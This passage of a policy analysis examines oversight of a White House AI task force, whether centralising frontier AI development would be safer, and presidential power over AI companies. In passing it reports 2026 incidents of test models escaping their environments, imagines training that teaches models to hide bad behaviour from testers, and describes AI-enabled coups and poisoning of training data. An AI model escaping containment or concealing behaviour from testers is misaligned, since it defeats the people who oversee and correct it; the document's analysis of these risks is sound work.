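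A third law, the Federal Advisory Committee Act, requires many advisory groups with outside members to hold open meetings and publish their papers. The law exempts groups made up entirely of full-time or permanent part-time federal officials, so the administration will probably say the Force is exempt. The report from the president's science advisers could be easier to get, because if his council of outside advisers writes it, the council would normally have to discuss it in public.

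These laws mainly govern what the public can see. The Freedom of Information Act states that it does not authorize agencies to withhold information from Congress, though the Justice Department has interpreted this provision as protecting committees and not individual members. A committee can also ask for presidential papers, but it has to expect a dispute over executive privilege.

### A precedent from 2001

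Congress has tried to investigate a White House task force of this kind before. In January 2001 President George W. Bush created a group under Vice President Dick Cheney to write a national energy policy. Two House Democrats, Henry Waxman and John Dingell, wanted to know which companies had met the group. Their party was in the minority and could not issue subpoenas, so they asked GAO to find out.

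Cheney refused to provide most of what GAO wanted, and in 2002 GAO sued him. A federal judge dismissed the case that December, ruling that GAO had not suffered the kind of injury needed to sue. The judge noted that no committee had issued a subpoena and neither chamber had authorised the suit. GAO did not appeal. Even under the 2017 law on GAO's access to records, the White House could argue that a presidential task force is not an agency.

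Two private groups also sued under the Federal Advisory Committee Act, arguing that industry lobbyists had effectively been members. An appeals court rejected the argument in 2005 because only officials had a vote or a veto.

Seeking the records from the agencies worked. The Energy Department had taken part in the group's work, and the Natural Resources Defense Council, an environmental organisation, sued the department for its records. In 2002 the department had to release thousands of pages, including many about its contacts with energy companies. Congress could likewise learn a lot about the Super Intelligence Force by asking the FTC, the Pentagon and the personnel office for their copies of its papers.

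### What lawmakers did in 2026

Congress looked at the administration's AI policy several times in 2026, mostly without using its power to compel answers. In January, a subcommittee of the House science committee held a hearing on the AI Action Plan, which the administration had published in July 2025, with the White House science adviser, Michael Kratsios, as its witness. Members could prepare because the plan was public. But the hearing took place almost five months before the June order, so they could not have asked about the NSA's new role or the framework.

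In October, Democratic senators wrote to the administration about the framework, which was still secret. House members separately asked about the use of AI in military operations. Senators Maria Cantwell, a Democrat, and Mike Rounds, a Republican, wrote a joint letter on federal AI policy.

None of these letters legally required a reply, and the Democratic senators had little leverage until the next Congress. A joint letter is stronger because an administration is more likely to need the votes of its own party's senators. Rounds also sits on the Appropriations Committee. Even so, one majority member's signature cannot replace a committee chair's support.

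The House request is especially difficult because courts defer most to a president over military secrets. Members could make a refusal harder to defend by asking first for the rules on matters such as who must approve the use of an AI system, and for records of errors in past operations. The Armed Services Committees can write such questions into the annual defence law, which the military wants Congress to pass.

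### Speed, cooperation and the role of Congress

The administration argues that the technology moves too fast for detailed rules. In the June order, it credits American success to talented companies and to its refusal to "stifle this innovation with overly burdensome regulation". It also accepts that advanced AI creates national security problems that several agencies have to handle together. The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Promotes Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026) presents the order as part of a wider effort to remove obstacles to AI. *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord* (Robles, 2026) reports that, at the signing of the company accord, the vice president praised the preference for working with AI companies instead of regulating them.

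This argument has some merit. Within about six weeks of the June order, the White House had announced a way for companies and infrastructure operators to share information about software flaws. Congress seldom passes a law that quickly. Companies may also tell the government more if they do not expect each disclosure to lead to a fine. Access to an unreleased model gives officials time to fix weaknesses before attackers can use the model. A president can replace a voluntary system quickly if it stops working.

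Critics have a good case that Congress has played too small a role, but Congress shares the blame with the president. He could create the Force without a new law, and Congress left him wide discretion by passing no general law on frontier AI. CBS News' *Trump and major AI executives sign "morally binding" voluntary controls* (2026) reported that calls for tighter limits were growing even as the companies signed.

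The case for speed does not explain the lack of reporting. The administration could have required a short annual report to Congress in the June order without delaying it. It could also publish a list of the companies in the framework without delaying any tests. Voluntary cooperation arguably needs more reporting than regulation does, because companies can leave without breaking any law. If two of the six signatories stopped using outside auditors, Congress would need to know that before deciding whether to make the audits compulsory. The accord allows for such a requirement by mentioning future laws or regulations.

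### What a new majority could compel in 2027

When Democrats take control of both chambers in January 2027, their committee chairs will be able to back requests with subpoenas. They could most easily obtain documents that agencies hold, including the charter, the unreleased framework, agreements with AI companies, minutes that agency officials kept, and instructions that the Force sent them. Committees with the right clearances could also ask for the hacking threshold, the list of covered models, and the NSA's reasons for each decision. They could discuss the numbers and company names in a public hearing if the NSA agreed to declassify them.

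Clayton, Ferguson, Michael and Kupor would be better first witnesses than Wiles. All four run or help run agencies that need money and legal authority from Congress, whereas presidents of both parties have resisted letting their closest White House advisers testify. A committee could ask each of them separately what the Force had told his agency to do, then compare the answers.

Committees could also ask AI companies what they reported to the Force and when, whether they had refused the government access to a model, and what their outside auditors had found. If the White House withheld its correspondence with the companies, committees could ask the companies for their copies. Members would need to protect security details, but they could still ask whether a company had kept the promises it made in September.

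Congress also has some control over the Force's money, even if the Force has no budget. Congress's annual spending laws bar agencies from jointly financing an interagency committee without specific approval in law. Another law bars an agency more than a year old from paying its expenses without a specific appropriation or authorisation. The administration could reply that the Force is not an agency and that each department pays its own people. Members can ask GAO for a legal opinion, which would at least require officials to explain who works for the Force and who pays them.

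Trump could veto a bill to abolish the Force, but the new majorities could put narrower conditions into a spending bill that he wanted to sign. For example, the bill could require the Force to give Congress its report and bar agencies from spending money on the incident system until they explain how it works. If Congress extends temporary funding to 19 March 2027, as proposed, the committees would have five weeks after the Force's report is due to read it, question Clayton about it and decide which conditions to put in the next bill.

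## Would a single government programme make frontier AI safer?

A single programme would probably reduce the pressure on American AI companies to cut corners, and it could make their most capable models harder to steal. But it might also push China to move faster, and outsiders would find it harder to catch the programme's mistakes. No government has tried this with frontier AI, so the debate relies on reasoning, simple mathematical models and comparisons with the atomic bomb.

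Whether a single government programme would make frontier AI safer depends partly on its design. Centralisation means moving decisions about frontier AI from several companies and agencies to one public authority, and there are at least four ways to do it.

| Design | Who builds the models | What the government controls | Competition between American companies |
|---|---|---|---|
| State-run project | Public employees at a government laboratory | Everything, including who may use the models | Ends at the frontier if the state bars private rivals |
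| Merger of labs | Company researchers in one joint venture | Goals, security and major decisions | Ends at the frontier |
| Partial control | Separate companies | Security rules, contracts and perhaps permission for large training runs | Continues within limits |
| International laboratory | Staff from several countries | Its share of the votes on a joint governing body | Ends at the frontier if members bar private rivals |

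The government might be able to create a single project without buying any company. In *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project*, Hastings-Woodhouse (2025) pointed to the Defense Production Act, which lets presidents allocate scarce supplies and make companies accept defence contracts. A president who claimed most of the advanced chips this way would leave private developers unable to train frontier models. It is unclear whether a president could do that without approval from Congress or the courts.

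The international version has had less attention from policymakers. The research organisation Forethought drafted a treaty for such a project in *An international project to develop AGI*. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI that matches or exceeds people at all cognitive tasks. When Forethought published *The International AGI Project Series* in January 2026, it said it did not plan to continue most of this work.

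### From the 2024 proposals to the present

The current debate began in June 2024, when Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, published a series of essays called *Situational Awareness*. In *IV. The Project*, he predicted that the US government would have some form of AGI project by 2027 or 2028. He expected the leading labs to merge more or less voluntarily, perhaps in a joint venture with a relationship to the Pentagon like Boeing's. A few hundred researchers would move to a secure site, and Congress would provide trillions of dollars for chips and power.

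Aschenbrenner presented a single government programme mainly as a forecast, but he also thought it was the only sane option. He expected superintelligence, meaning AI much smarter than people, to be the world's most powerful weapon, and he did not want a chief executive or a start-up's board to command it. He suggested that the Senate should confirm the programme's key officials, since Congress had not been told about the Manhattan Project.

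That November, the *2024 Report to Congress* (2024) of the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, called for a "Manhattan Project-like program" to reach AGI first. Despite the name, it specifically proposed multi-year contracts and funding for leading AI, cloud and data-centre companies, which would not necessarily merge them. Axios (2025), which interviewed two of the commissioners, noted that the Trump administration and Congress preferred a light touch with the industry.

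Congress has not created such a programme. By December 2026 the companies were still competing, and the government was trying to influence them through a voluntary accord, classified testing and the Super Intelligence Force. *Soft Nationalization*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, had predicted something like this. It argued that full consolidation was legally, politically and practically unlikely, and that officials would instead use one policy measure after another as security concerns grew. Its forecast has been better than Aschenbrenner's so far, although his deadline has not passed.

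In 2026, people with quite different aims took up the idea of government ownership. The Cairo Review's *Will Washington and Beijing Nationalize AI Labs?* credits a dispute between the Pentagon and Anthropic early that year over military uses of AI with bringing the question to the public. In August, Schneier on Security's *If the Markets Reject OpenAI and Anthropic, the US Should Nationalize Them* (2026) proposed turning the two companies into national laboratories under democratic control if investors abandoned them. In *No Bailouts, Just Confiscations*, Ackerman (2026) wanted the American left to call for seizing what he called "a deeply dangerous enterprise" that was embedding itself in the security state.

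By September, Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI had disclosed incidents with test models. These incidents made it harder to argue that the companies could manage the risks alone, but they did not show that a government would do better.

The most direct opposition came from Adam Thierer of the libertarian-leaning R Street Institute, who argued in *The United States Must Reject Government Control of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) that every major technological revolution produces calls for central management or public ownership. Many of the earlier fears proved exaggerated, which is a good reason to be cautious about such calls. But governments did take control of nuclear weapons, and few people regret that, so the pattern alone is not enough to decide what to do about AI.

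### Would fewer competitors cut fewer corners?

The first argument for centralisation is that competition can discourage safety testing. A company that spends three extra months on safety tests may lose customers and investors to one that does not. If one programme did all the frontier work in the United States, it would face no domestic competition.

Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013) modelled this argument mathematically in *Racing to the Precipice*. In their model, *n* teams race to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability drawn at random between 0 and a maximum, *µ*, and then chooses a safety level, *s*, between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (total safety). The team with the highest capability minus safety level wins, so a team can make up for lower capability by taking fewer precautions. The winner's AI works safely with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster.

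The teams also care who wins. Each values its own success at 1, any disaster at 0, and another team's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* is "enmity". A team with an enmity of 0 does not mind who succeeds, while a team with an enmity of 1 considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

In the simplest version, no team knows how capable anyone is, including itself. Suppose one team lowers its safety level by a tiny amount. Its chance of winning rises by that amount divided by *µ*, and winning instead of losing is worth *s* × *e* to it. The cost is that its AI is now slightly more dangerous, which matters only if the team would have won anyway, and it has a 1 in *n* chance of that. The gain and the cost balance when

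*s* = *µ* / (*e* × *n*).

If *µ* is at least *e* × *n*, every team takes full precautions. The table gives the results when *µ* is 1.

| Teams | Enmity | Safety level they choose | Chance of disaster |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1 | 0.2 | 80% |
| 2 | 1 | 0.5 | 50% |
| 5 | 0.4 | 0.5 | 50% |
| 2 | 0.4 | 1 | 0% |

In this version of the model, the risk depends on the number of teams multiplied by their enmity. Going from five teams to two cuts the risk from 80 to 50 per cent if enmity stays at 1. But suppose the five are companies that would only mildly regret losing to one another, with an enmity of 0.4, and governments combine them into two national projects that each see the other's victory as a catastrophe, with an enmity of 1. The risk is then 50 per cent both before and after the merger. These percentages are not forecasts, but they show that the benefit of a merger depends on the assumption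 that it does not make the remaining rivals more hostile.

The model also assumes that a team that takes full precautions cannot cause a disaster. This assumption favours centralisation even more, because a lone project in the model has no reason to hurry and would be perfectly safe. In reality, nobody knows how to guarantee that a very capable AI system will behave as intended, so even a careful monopoly could cause a disaster.

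More teams can reduce the danger when each team knows its own capability but not the others'. If *µ* is 5 and enmity is 0.5, the formula gives a 3 per cent chance of disaster with two teams and about 1.3 per cent with five. The risk falls because only weak teams take risks in this version, and a weak team is less likely to win when there are more teams. When *µ* is lower, so that capability matters less, extra teams increase the risk in this version too.

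Armstrong and colleagues also found that teams take fewer precautions when they know how capable their rivals are, which weakens the case for more disclosure. With two teams, and *µ* and enmity both at 1, the risk rises from 50 per cent when the teams have no information to 67 per cent when they have full information. *Information Hazards in AI Races*, a later model, assumes that developers divide their resources between performance and safety, and examines several ways knowledge of a rival could change that division.

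A newer economic model suggests that AI might be safer with fewer, better-funded developers. The University of Chicago's Harris School of Public Policy reported that giving companies extra resources can improve safety in some markets with few players, because the companies can then work on both safety and capability. Wioletta Dziuda, one of the researchers, suggested limiting the number of competitors and then supporting those that remain. That would be as much a reason for a small, well-funded industry as for a single public programme.

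Competition also has benefits that Armstrong and colleagues left out. Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024) points out that companies can gain by exposing flaws in a competitor's system, publishing safety research to look responsible, or selling a safer product to customers who can tell the difference. Teams inside a single programme could still race one another for promotion or computing time. Regulation could also limit the race without merging the companies.

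That last reply is weaker than it was in 2024, because Congress has still passed no general law on frontier AI. The realistic alternative to a central programme may be several lightly regulated companies rather than well-regulated ones. But a government that cannot write good rules for AI companies may not be able to run a good AI programme either. Forethought similarly argues that both options depend on the same government's competence.

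### Would the models be harder to steal?

Training an AI model produces a set of numbers, called weights, that determine how the model behaves. A thief who copies the weights can run the model without paying to train it, and can remove its safeguards. Hastings-Woodhouse cites a study by the research organisation RAND, which found that companies might be unable to stop the best-equipped states from stealing weights without government help.

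*America's Superintelligence Project* (2025), a report by the consultancy Gladstone AI, says that the Chinese Communist Party has almost certainly penetrated every frontier lab in the United States. Aschenbrenner thought that security alone justified a government project. Intelligence agencies could vet and monitor researchers, warn them about particular spies, and guard the data centres.

A single programme would have fewer separate security systems to defend and more money to defend them. It would also be a more attractive target. Forethought suggests that China might attack such a programme earlier and harder, before its defences were ready. If the programme had more buildings and employees than the separate companies would have had in total, it could even give attackers more ways in. Government control does not guarantee secrecy either, since Soviet spies penetrated the Manhattan Project.

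The evidence on theft supports government help with security much more than it supports a merger. Officials could give several companies the same intelligence and require the same protections of each. Defending several sites would cost more, but the companies have a strong commercial reason to keep their weights secret and could pay part of the cost. The case for one programme is strongest if the government has too few skilled people to protect several companies.

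The 2026 incidents also differed from theft because the models themselves got out of their test environments. Armed guards and background checks would not have stopped the models. Developers need to isolate the computers used for testing, limit what models can reach, and monitor what they do. A central programme could impose those controls everywhere at once, but so could a binding rule. A classified programme would also be under less pressure to tell the public when its controls failed.

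### Could one authority pause?

Supporters of centralisation often want to combine the United States' AI chips to widen its lead over China. In theory, a bigger lead would give the country time to stop and fix a dangerous model. Aschenbrenner wanted to "spend some of our lead" on safety, and he pointed out that separate companies would have to coordinate to do this, because none of them wants to stop while the others continue.

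Suppose American companies working separately would reach a dangerous level of capability in 18 months and China in 24, giving the United States a six-month lead. If combining the companies' chips cut the American time to 12 months, the lead would grow to a year. But if China responded by combining its own chips and needed only 16 months, the lead would fall to four months, leaving less time for safety than if the American companies had stayed separate.

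Forethought lists several reasons why the American programme might not speed up as much as its supporters hope. A large government project would probably be more bureaucratic, and fewer competing labs could mean fewer new ideas. China might try to slow the programme down, for instance by blockading Taiwan, where most advanced chips are made.

The people running a programme also have to be willing to use its power to pause. If a president persuades Congress to spend heavily on beating China, stopping near the end will be politically difficult. The Manhattan Project is a discouraging example. Many of its scientists joined because they feared a German bomb, but the work continued after Germany surrendered in May 1945.

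Hastings-Woodhouse takes no position on whether to centralise, but proposes ways to make a pause more likely if the government does. The project would set danger thresholds in advance. Technical staff as well as leaders could trigger an emergency stop. Before starting each new stage, developers would have to make a positive case that it was safe. A board of technical experts, with legal authority from Congress, would approve or reject new training runs. A team separate from the managers would estimate the chance of a catastrophe at each checkpoint.

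The project's leaders would also need bad news quickly. Hastings-Woodhouse suggests copying CRITIC, a system that US agencies have used since 1959 to send urgent warnings to the president and other senior officials. In its first year, it cut the time for critical intelligence to reach the White House from nine and a half hours to less than one. Staff who disagreed with a safety decision could use a formal dissent channel, where a representative would keep them anonymous.

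A single authority could also make testing more consistent. When Hastings-Woodhouse wrote, OpenAI's safety policy called for new tests each time the effective computing power behind a model doubled. Anthropic waited for a fourfold increase and Google DeepMind for a sixfold one. Effective computing power counts better algorithms as well as more chips. A central programme would have one threshold, and could lower it without the risk that a domestic competitor would keep a higher one. A regulator could do the same if Congress gave it the power.

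### What if the single project makes a mistake?

Some supporters of centralisation argue that each extra project is another chance for something to go irreversibly wrong. If five projects each had an independent 5 per cent chance of causing an irreversible disaster, the chance that at least one would do so is about 23 per cent. A single project would then be safer unless losing outside checks raised its risk from 5 per cent to above 23 per cent, which would be a very large increase.

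But the companies' risks are correlated. AI companies hire from one another, use similar methods and train on much of the same data. If they all share the same undetected flaw, five companies add little more risk than one, because they will tend to fail together. Finding the flaw then matters most, and rival companies have both the expertise and the motive to look for it. The advantage of a single project therefore shrinks as the companies' methods become more alike.

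A single project could also spread errors more widely. If it used one method to train models to follow instructions, and that method taught them to hide bad behaviour from testers, every model it supplied might have the same fault. Its testers might miss the fault because they shared the designers' assumptions. Hastings-Woodhouse recommends giving different safety teams different research approaches for this reason, and adding an internal audit team. These measures are sensible, but all the teams would still work for the same project, and its leaders could end an approach they disliked. Researchers who disagreed would have no other frontier lab in the country to join.

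Forethought tentatively concludes that centralisation would probably do more harm than good, mainly because it would concentrate power. Its researchers stress that they are very uncertain, and that the difference between a good and a bad version of either arrangement matters more than the number of projects.

### How would China react?

*The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) argues that the case for racing to superintelligence defeats itself. Supporters of a race assume that the first country to build superintelligence would gain a decisive military advantage, even over countries with nuclear weapons. Katzke and Futerman accept this for the sake of argument, then consider what China would do if it believed the same about an American project.

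If Chinese spies could steal the work, the United States would lose much of its lead. If they could not, China might attack the project before it was finished. Katzke and Futerman see only three ways to avoid both outcomes, and each has a problem. If China did not understand what was at stake, there would be no race to win. The United States might hide its progress, but the energy use, supply chains and staff of such a large project would reveal it. If China held off because it thought it could win, the race would be so close that neither side could spare time for safety.

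The argument is coherent, but it depends on AI giving an all-or-nothing military advantage. If AI improved military power gradually, China could catch up or adapt and would have less reason to attack, and the United States would have less reason to concentrate its efforts in one project.

Katzke and Futerman describe the choice between racing and holding back as a "trust dilemma", in which each country would prefer to hold back if it believed the other would too. In their example, each side gets a payoff of 10 if both hold back and 1 if both race. If only one races, it gets 2 and the other gets 0. With these numbers, a country should hold back if it sees more than a one in nine chance that its rival will do the same. But if racing alone were worth 12, each country would do better to race whatever the other did, which is a prisoner's dilemma. Which dilemma applies therefore depends mostly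 on the value of winning. Katzke and Futerman put that value low because the winner could lose control of its superintelligence or see its own democracy collapse.

Recent work has extended this argument. In *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026) use a mathematical model to argue that self-interest could lead countries to agree to a moratorium on superintelligence. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (October 2026) warns that a race would make a crisis over Taiwan more likely to turn into war.

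In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) oppose a Manhattan Project for AI, although they also doubt that countries can rely on promises to hold back. They picture the US government sending the country's chips and best researchers, many of them Chinese nationals, to a desert compound visible by satellite. They expect China to respond in stages, perhaps first spying on the project and then secretly corrupting its training data. If that failed, China could launch cyberattacks on cooling systems or nearby power stations and, as a last resort, bomb the data centres.

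Hendrycks and colleagues think that putting the data centres underground would not make them secure, because hackers and disloyal employees could still compromise them. Building underground could also take three to five times as long and raise the total cost to several hundred billion dollars. Hendrycks and colleagues think the threat of sabotage already deters every major power from trying to build superintelligence alone, and they call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction.

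Sabotage may deter less reliably than nuclear retaliation. A missile launch is easy to recognise, but governments may disagree about when an AI project has become dangerous enough to attack, and a secret cyberattack might only delay it. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* cites a critique by David Abecassis of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, who identified changes the proposal would need to meet the conditions for deterrence.

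These objections apply to any American attempt to win a race to superintelligence, including one by private companies, since a company on the verge of superintelligence would frighten China too. A state programme adds an official declaration of intent and, if all the computers are in one place, an easier target.

A central programme could also make an international agreement easier. Katzke and Futerman think countries could verify a ban because a superintelligence project would be easy to tell apart from ordinary civilian AI, but this is doubtful while companies train frontier models in data centres that also serve customers. A single, separate state project would be easier to inspect, and a president could order it to stop. Hastings-Woodhouse would give the project a team to develop inspection technology. The programme could therefore start a race or help to end one, depending on what the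 president and Congress told it to do.

### Does the nuclear comparison help?

Both sides rely on nuclear history. Aschenbrenner saw the Manhattan Project as a model, while Hendrycks and colleagues drew on the later stand-off between nuclear powers to argue against repeating the project. The Modern War Institute's *An Algorithmic Loosening of the Atomic Screw* observes that officials and experts regularly make such comparisons, and asks how useful the comparisons are.

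In *The Manhattan Project Mindset*, Gibbons (2026) argues that comparisons to the Manhattan Project are steering AI policy off course. She notes that Energy Secretary Chris Wright called the AI race "Manhattan Project 2" in February 2025. She wants the government to have more time to deal with the dangers of advanced AI, a goal that is hard to reconcile with a project whose purpose is speed.

Gibbons does find the comparison useful in one respect, which is that both cases give one person a frightening amount of responsibility. An American president can order a nuclear launch without anyone else's agreement, and the head of an AI company can release a model that might eventually harm millions of people. But nuclear weapons are not released to the public. They do their damage when someone launches them, whereas a released model does damage later, when some of its many users use it for crime,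 sabotage or deception.

An AI programme that copied the Manhattan Project would constantly have to decide which members of the public could use its models. This is a serious problem, and one that the Manhattan Project never faced with the atomic bomb. If the programme kept its models secret, it would prevent some misuse but also withhold tools that doctors, scientists and businesses want. If it released them, it would face the same problem of misuse that companies face now.

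Gibbons's distinction is less helpful for accidents inside a lab. In the 2026 incidents, the danger came from the models' own actions, not from malicious customers. A secure site with strict controls might help with that kind of risk in the way a nuclear site does.

Her point about individual responsibility also weakens Aschenbrenner's case. He compared private control of superintelligence to letting a company's chief executive command the nuclear arsenal. But copying nuclear command would move the decision from several executives to one president.

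The two technologies also have different economics. In 1942 no company sold atomic bombs, so the government did not have to take over an existing industry. AI companies already have the researchers, the customers and much of the computing power. A bomb design also stays useful for years, while frontier models lose their value within months as newer ones appear, as Schneier on Security notes. A central AI programme would have to keep paying for new models to stay ahead.

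The closest parallel is probably between advanced chips and enriched uranium. Both are scarce, expensive and hard to make, and a government that controls the supply has some control over who can build the final product. Hendrycks and colleagues use this parallel to argue for tracking chips and stopping smugglers, and a government can do both without merging labs.

### Central control over separate labs

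Forethought describes two arrangements that would capture some of the benefits of a single programme. In one, a central project would do only the expensive first stage of training and the safety tests. It would then share models close to the frontier with private companies, which would adapt them and compete to sell them. Outside experts could check those models for faults, but every company's product would start from the same training and might share its flaws.

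Another option is for companies to stay separate but need a central body's approval before training a significantly more capable model. This is closer to what the evidence supports. One authority could stop a dangerous training run, and several labs could still check one another's work. China would probably find this less threatening than a state project to build superintelligence, although it would do nothing to slow Chinese labs.

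The approving body would need to know enough to judge the companies' evidence, and would have to resist lobbying by the companies and pressure from politicians who wanted to go faster. It would also need a new law, because the September accord and the June order's testing framework are voluntary.

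## Would central control give the executive too much power?

Central control could give the executive too much power, especially if a president set up the programme alone. Presidents can already put heavy pressure on AI companies through contracts, subsidies and emergency laws, though they probably cannot take over a company without Congress. But leaving frontier AI with private companies also concentrates power, giving it to company leaders whom voters cannot remove.

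### What a president can do without a new law

The leading case on presidential power over private industry is *Youngstown Sheet & Tube Co. v. Sawyer* (1952). The Supreme Court ruled 6–3 against President Truman's seizure of most of the country's steel mills, which he had ordered during the Korean War to avert a strike. Judges now rely mostly on a separate opinion by Justice Robert Jackson, who sorted presidential actions into three categories according to what Congress had done.

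- If Congress has authorised the action, the president's power is at its greatest, and courts will rarely stop him.
- If Congress has neither authorised nor forbidden it, the president acts in a "zone of twilight", where the result depends on the circumstances.
- If the action goes against what Congress wants, the president's power is "at its lowest ebb".

Jackson put the steel seizure in the last category because Congress had provided other ways to deal with strikes and had declined in 1947 to add seizure to them.

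A president who seized an AI company today would have even less legal support than Truman had. The Defense Production Act of 1950 included a power to requisition property, but Truman did not use it, and his lawyers called its procedures "much too cumbersome, involved, and time-consuming". Congress let that power expire in 1953, according to Taxpayers for Common Sense. A selective service law still lets a president take over a plant whose owner refuses to fill a military order, but it covers only goods that Congress has authorised exclusively for the armed forces, which is unlikely to include a general-purpose AI model.

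### The Defense Production Act today

The remaining parts of the Defense Production Act give the president a lot of power. The Congressional Research Service's *The DPA Modernization Act of 2026* (2026) describes three. Title I lets the president make companies accept federal contracts and fill them before other orders. Title III lets him offer loans, guarantees, purchases and subsidies to expand the supply of goods that matter for defence. Title VII includes a power to arrange voluntary agreements among companies. Companies that join one gain a defence against antitrust suits, which would matter if a president wanted rival AI labs to pool their work.

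To use Title I, the president must find that a material is scarce, critical and essential to national defence, and that the government cannot meet its needs without seriously disrupting the civilian market. Advanced chips could meet these conditions. A trained model fits them less well because a company can supply it to the government without taking it away from other customers, although the chips that run it are scarce.

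Title I also probably does not let the government demand a changed product. Commerce Department rules allow a company to reject a priority order if the buyer won't accept its usual terms of sale, or if the company does not supply the item ordered. An AI company could make the untested argument that its limits on use are usual terms and that a model without safeguards is a different product.

In early December 2026, most of the Defense Production Act's powers were due to expire on 11 December. The U.S. Congress had extended them from 30 September in a stopgap spending law, which passed the Senate by 90 votes to 6 and the House by 370 to 48, as Smith (2026) reported in *CR Funds Agencies at FY 2026 Levels Through Dec. 11*. The powers had lapsed at least twice in the previous 40 years, from October 1990 to August 1991 and in October and November 2025, according to Taxpayers for Common Sense.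 The Congressional Research Service's *Reauthorizing the Defense Production Act* lists four sections that never expire, including the one on voluntary agreements.

These deadlines give Congress a chance to change the terms. In April 2026 the House Financial Services Committee voted 41 to 0 for a bill that would renew the act until 2031 and let presidents use Title I only in a declared national emergency, natural disaster or public health emergency. The new condition is weaker than it looks, because presidents declare national emergencies themselves. The bill would also loosen Congress's control over spending. Congress must now pass a law before the government can spend more than $50 million on purchases and subsidies to fix a single industrial shortage. The bill would instead only require officials to notify Congress of spending above $100 million.

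Recent spending under the Defense Production Act suggests why written direction from Congress matters. In July 2025 Congress provided $1 billion for use under the act. Republicans wrote no further direction into the law, to avoid breaking budget rules, according to Roll Call's *Defense Production Act funds steered to GOP-backed energy projects* (2026). The administration has since offered money from the fund for a gas pipeline, power lines and up to $425 million of upgrades to coal-fired power stations. In October 2026, weeks before the midterm elections, it announced the pipeline and power line grants alongside Republican House members who faced serious challengers. Republicans in Congress had wanted the money to go to energy, but the law contains no requirement that critics could hold officials to. A similar fund for AI would have the same fault.

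### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

A president can also use the government's power as a customer. The federal government has used Anthropic's model, Claude, since 2024, and the company won its first direct Pentagon contract in 2025, according to *Developments in Anthropic Challenges to Department of War Supply Chain Risk "Designation"*. (The administration calls the Defense Department the Department of War.) In early 2026 the Pentagon wanted to use Claude for "all lawful purposes", but Anthropic insisted on two exceptions, mass surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous weapons, according to Axios' *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* (2026).

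Pete Hegseth, the defence secretary, warned that he could invoke the Defense Production Act. On 27 February, President Trump instead told federal agencies on social media to stop using Anthropic's products, and Hegseth told the Pentagon to label the company a supply-chain risk. Neither cited a legal authority, according to Willkie's *Anthropic Designated a Supply Chain Risk* (2026), a law firm note. The two threats were hard to reconcile, because Title I of the Act is for things that national defence cannot do without, whereas the label treated Claude as too dangerous for the Pentagon to use.

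The Pentagon then issued two formal designations under different laws, so the dispute went to two courts, as Anthropic (2026) explained in its brief to the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington. In California, Judge Rita Lin blocked one designation on 26 March. On 8 April the D.C. Circuit refused to suspend the other but agreed to decide the case quickly, according to the Washington Examiner's *Anthropic loses bid to block Pentagon’s ‘supply chain risk’ designation* (2026). Anthropic won again in California in August, but a month later the D.C. Circuit upheld the exclusion of Claude by two votes to one.

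The 2018 law in the Washington case lets the head of an agency exclude a supplier if doing so is necessary to reduce a supply-chain risk and no less intrusive measure is reasonably available. It defines this risk as the chance that someone will "sabotage, maliciously introduce unwanted function, extract data, or otherwise manipulate" a product to disrupt or spy on its use.

In the D.C. Circuit's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026), the majority held that Claude fitted this definition. Restrictions that Anthropic builds into the model had more than once stopped it from doing what government users asked. A dispute over whether the contract allowed the use of Claude in a military operation abroad had also left the Pentagon unsure that the model would work when needed. The judges rejected Anthropic's free speech claim because they concluded that the Pentagon had excluded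 the company for refusing a contract term, not for supporting AI regulation. They also found that the company had received prompt notice and a fair chance to respond.

The Pentagon should be able to choose a supplier whose product does what it needs, and a commander reasonably worries about software that might refuse an order. But the decision is less convincing as a reading of the 2018 law. Sabotage and malicious functions are hostile and usually secret acts, while Anthropic had written its limits into a contract that the government signed. CCIA's *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) called the decision troubling and said it increased uncertainty for contractors. CCIA is a trade association for technology companies, so its members have an interest, but the concern is fair because an agency could now describe many built-in safeguards as security risks.

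Hegseth did not take control of Anthropic, and the company kept its limits. But the designation can bar Pentagon contractors from using Claude in their work for the department, so a supplier that refuses may lose much more than one contract. If other companies decide to accept use for "all lawful purposes", the only remaining limits will be legal ones, and some of those are weak. For example, the Pentagon's main policy on autonomous weapons is an internal directive that the department can rewrite.

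Congress had little effect on the outcome. Senior members of both parties on the Senate's defence committees urged the two sides to settle, and Senator Elissa Slotkin, a Democrat, introduced a bill to limit autonomous weapons and domestic surveillance. In *Reading through the Lines of the FY2027 NDAA*, an article on the annual defence bill, Field (2026) described a year of public disagreements between Congress and the Pentagon. One of the clearest attempts to limit the department in that bill concerned a different power, its purchases of shares in companies. Williams (2026) reported in *NDAA provisions would reshape Pentagon’s use of ownership stakes in private companies* that a Senate panel wanted to restrict these purchases, create an oversight board and require briefings for Congress.

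### Could a small group use AI to seize power?

The Anthropic dispute took place within the law, and judges could review it. *AI-Enabled Coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025) considers a much worse possibility, in which a few people use AI to take power illegally and keep it.

The argument that central control would give the executive too much power starts from the fact that even a dictator depends on soldiers, officials and workers, who can refuse to cooperate. In December 2024 President Yoon Suk Yeol of South Korea declared martial law and sent troops to the parliament, but legislators got inside and voted to end it within hours. The country's Constitutional Court later said they could do so partly because soldiers and police had carried out their orders half-heartedly. AI systems doing the same jobs might carry out such orders without hesitation.

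Davidson and colleagues describe three ways AI could remove this protection. In one, a head of state replaces people with AI systems that obey only him. This would be most dangerous in the armed forces, where competition with other countries might lead commanders to adopt autonomous weapons too quickly. Outside the military, obedient systems could help a government watch its opponents, censor them and spread propaganda.

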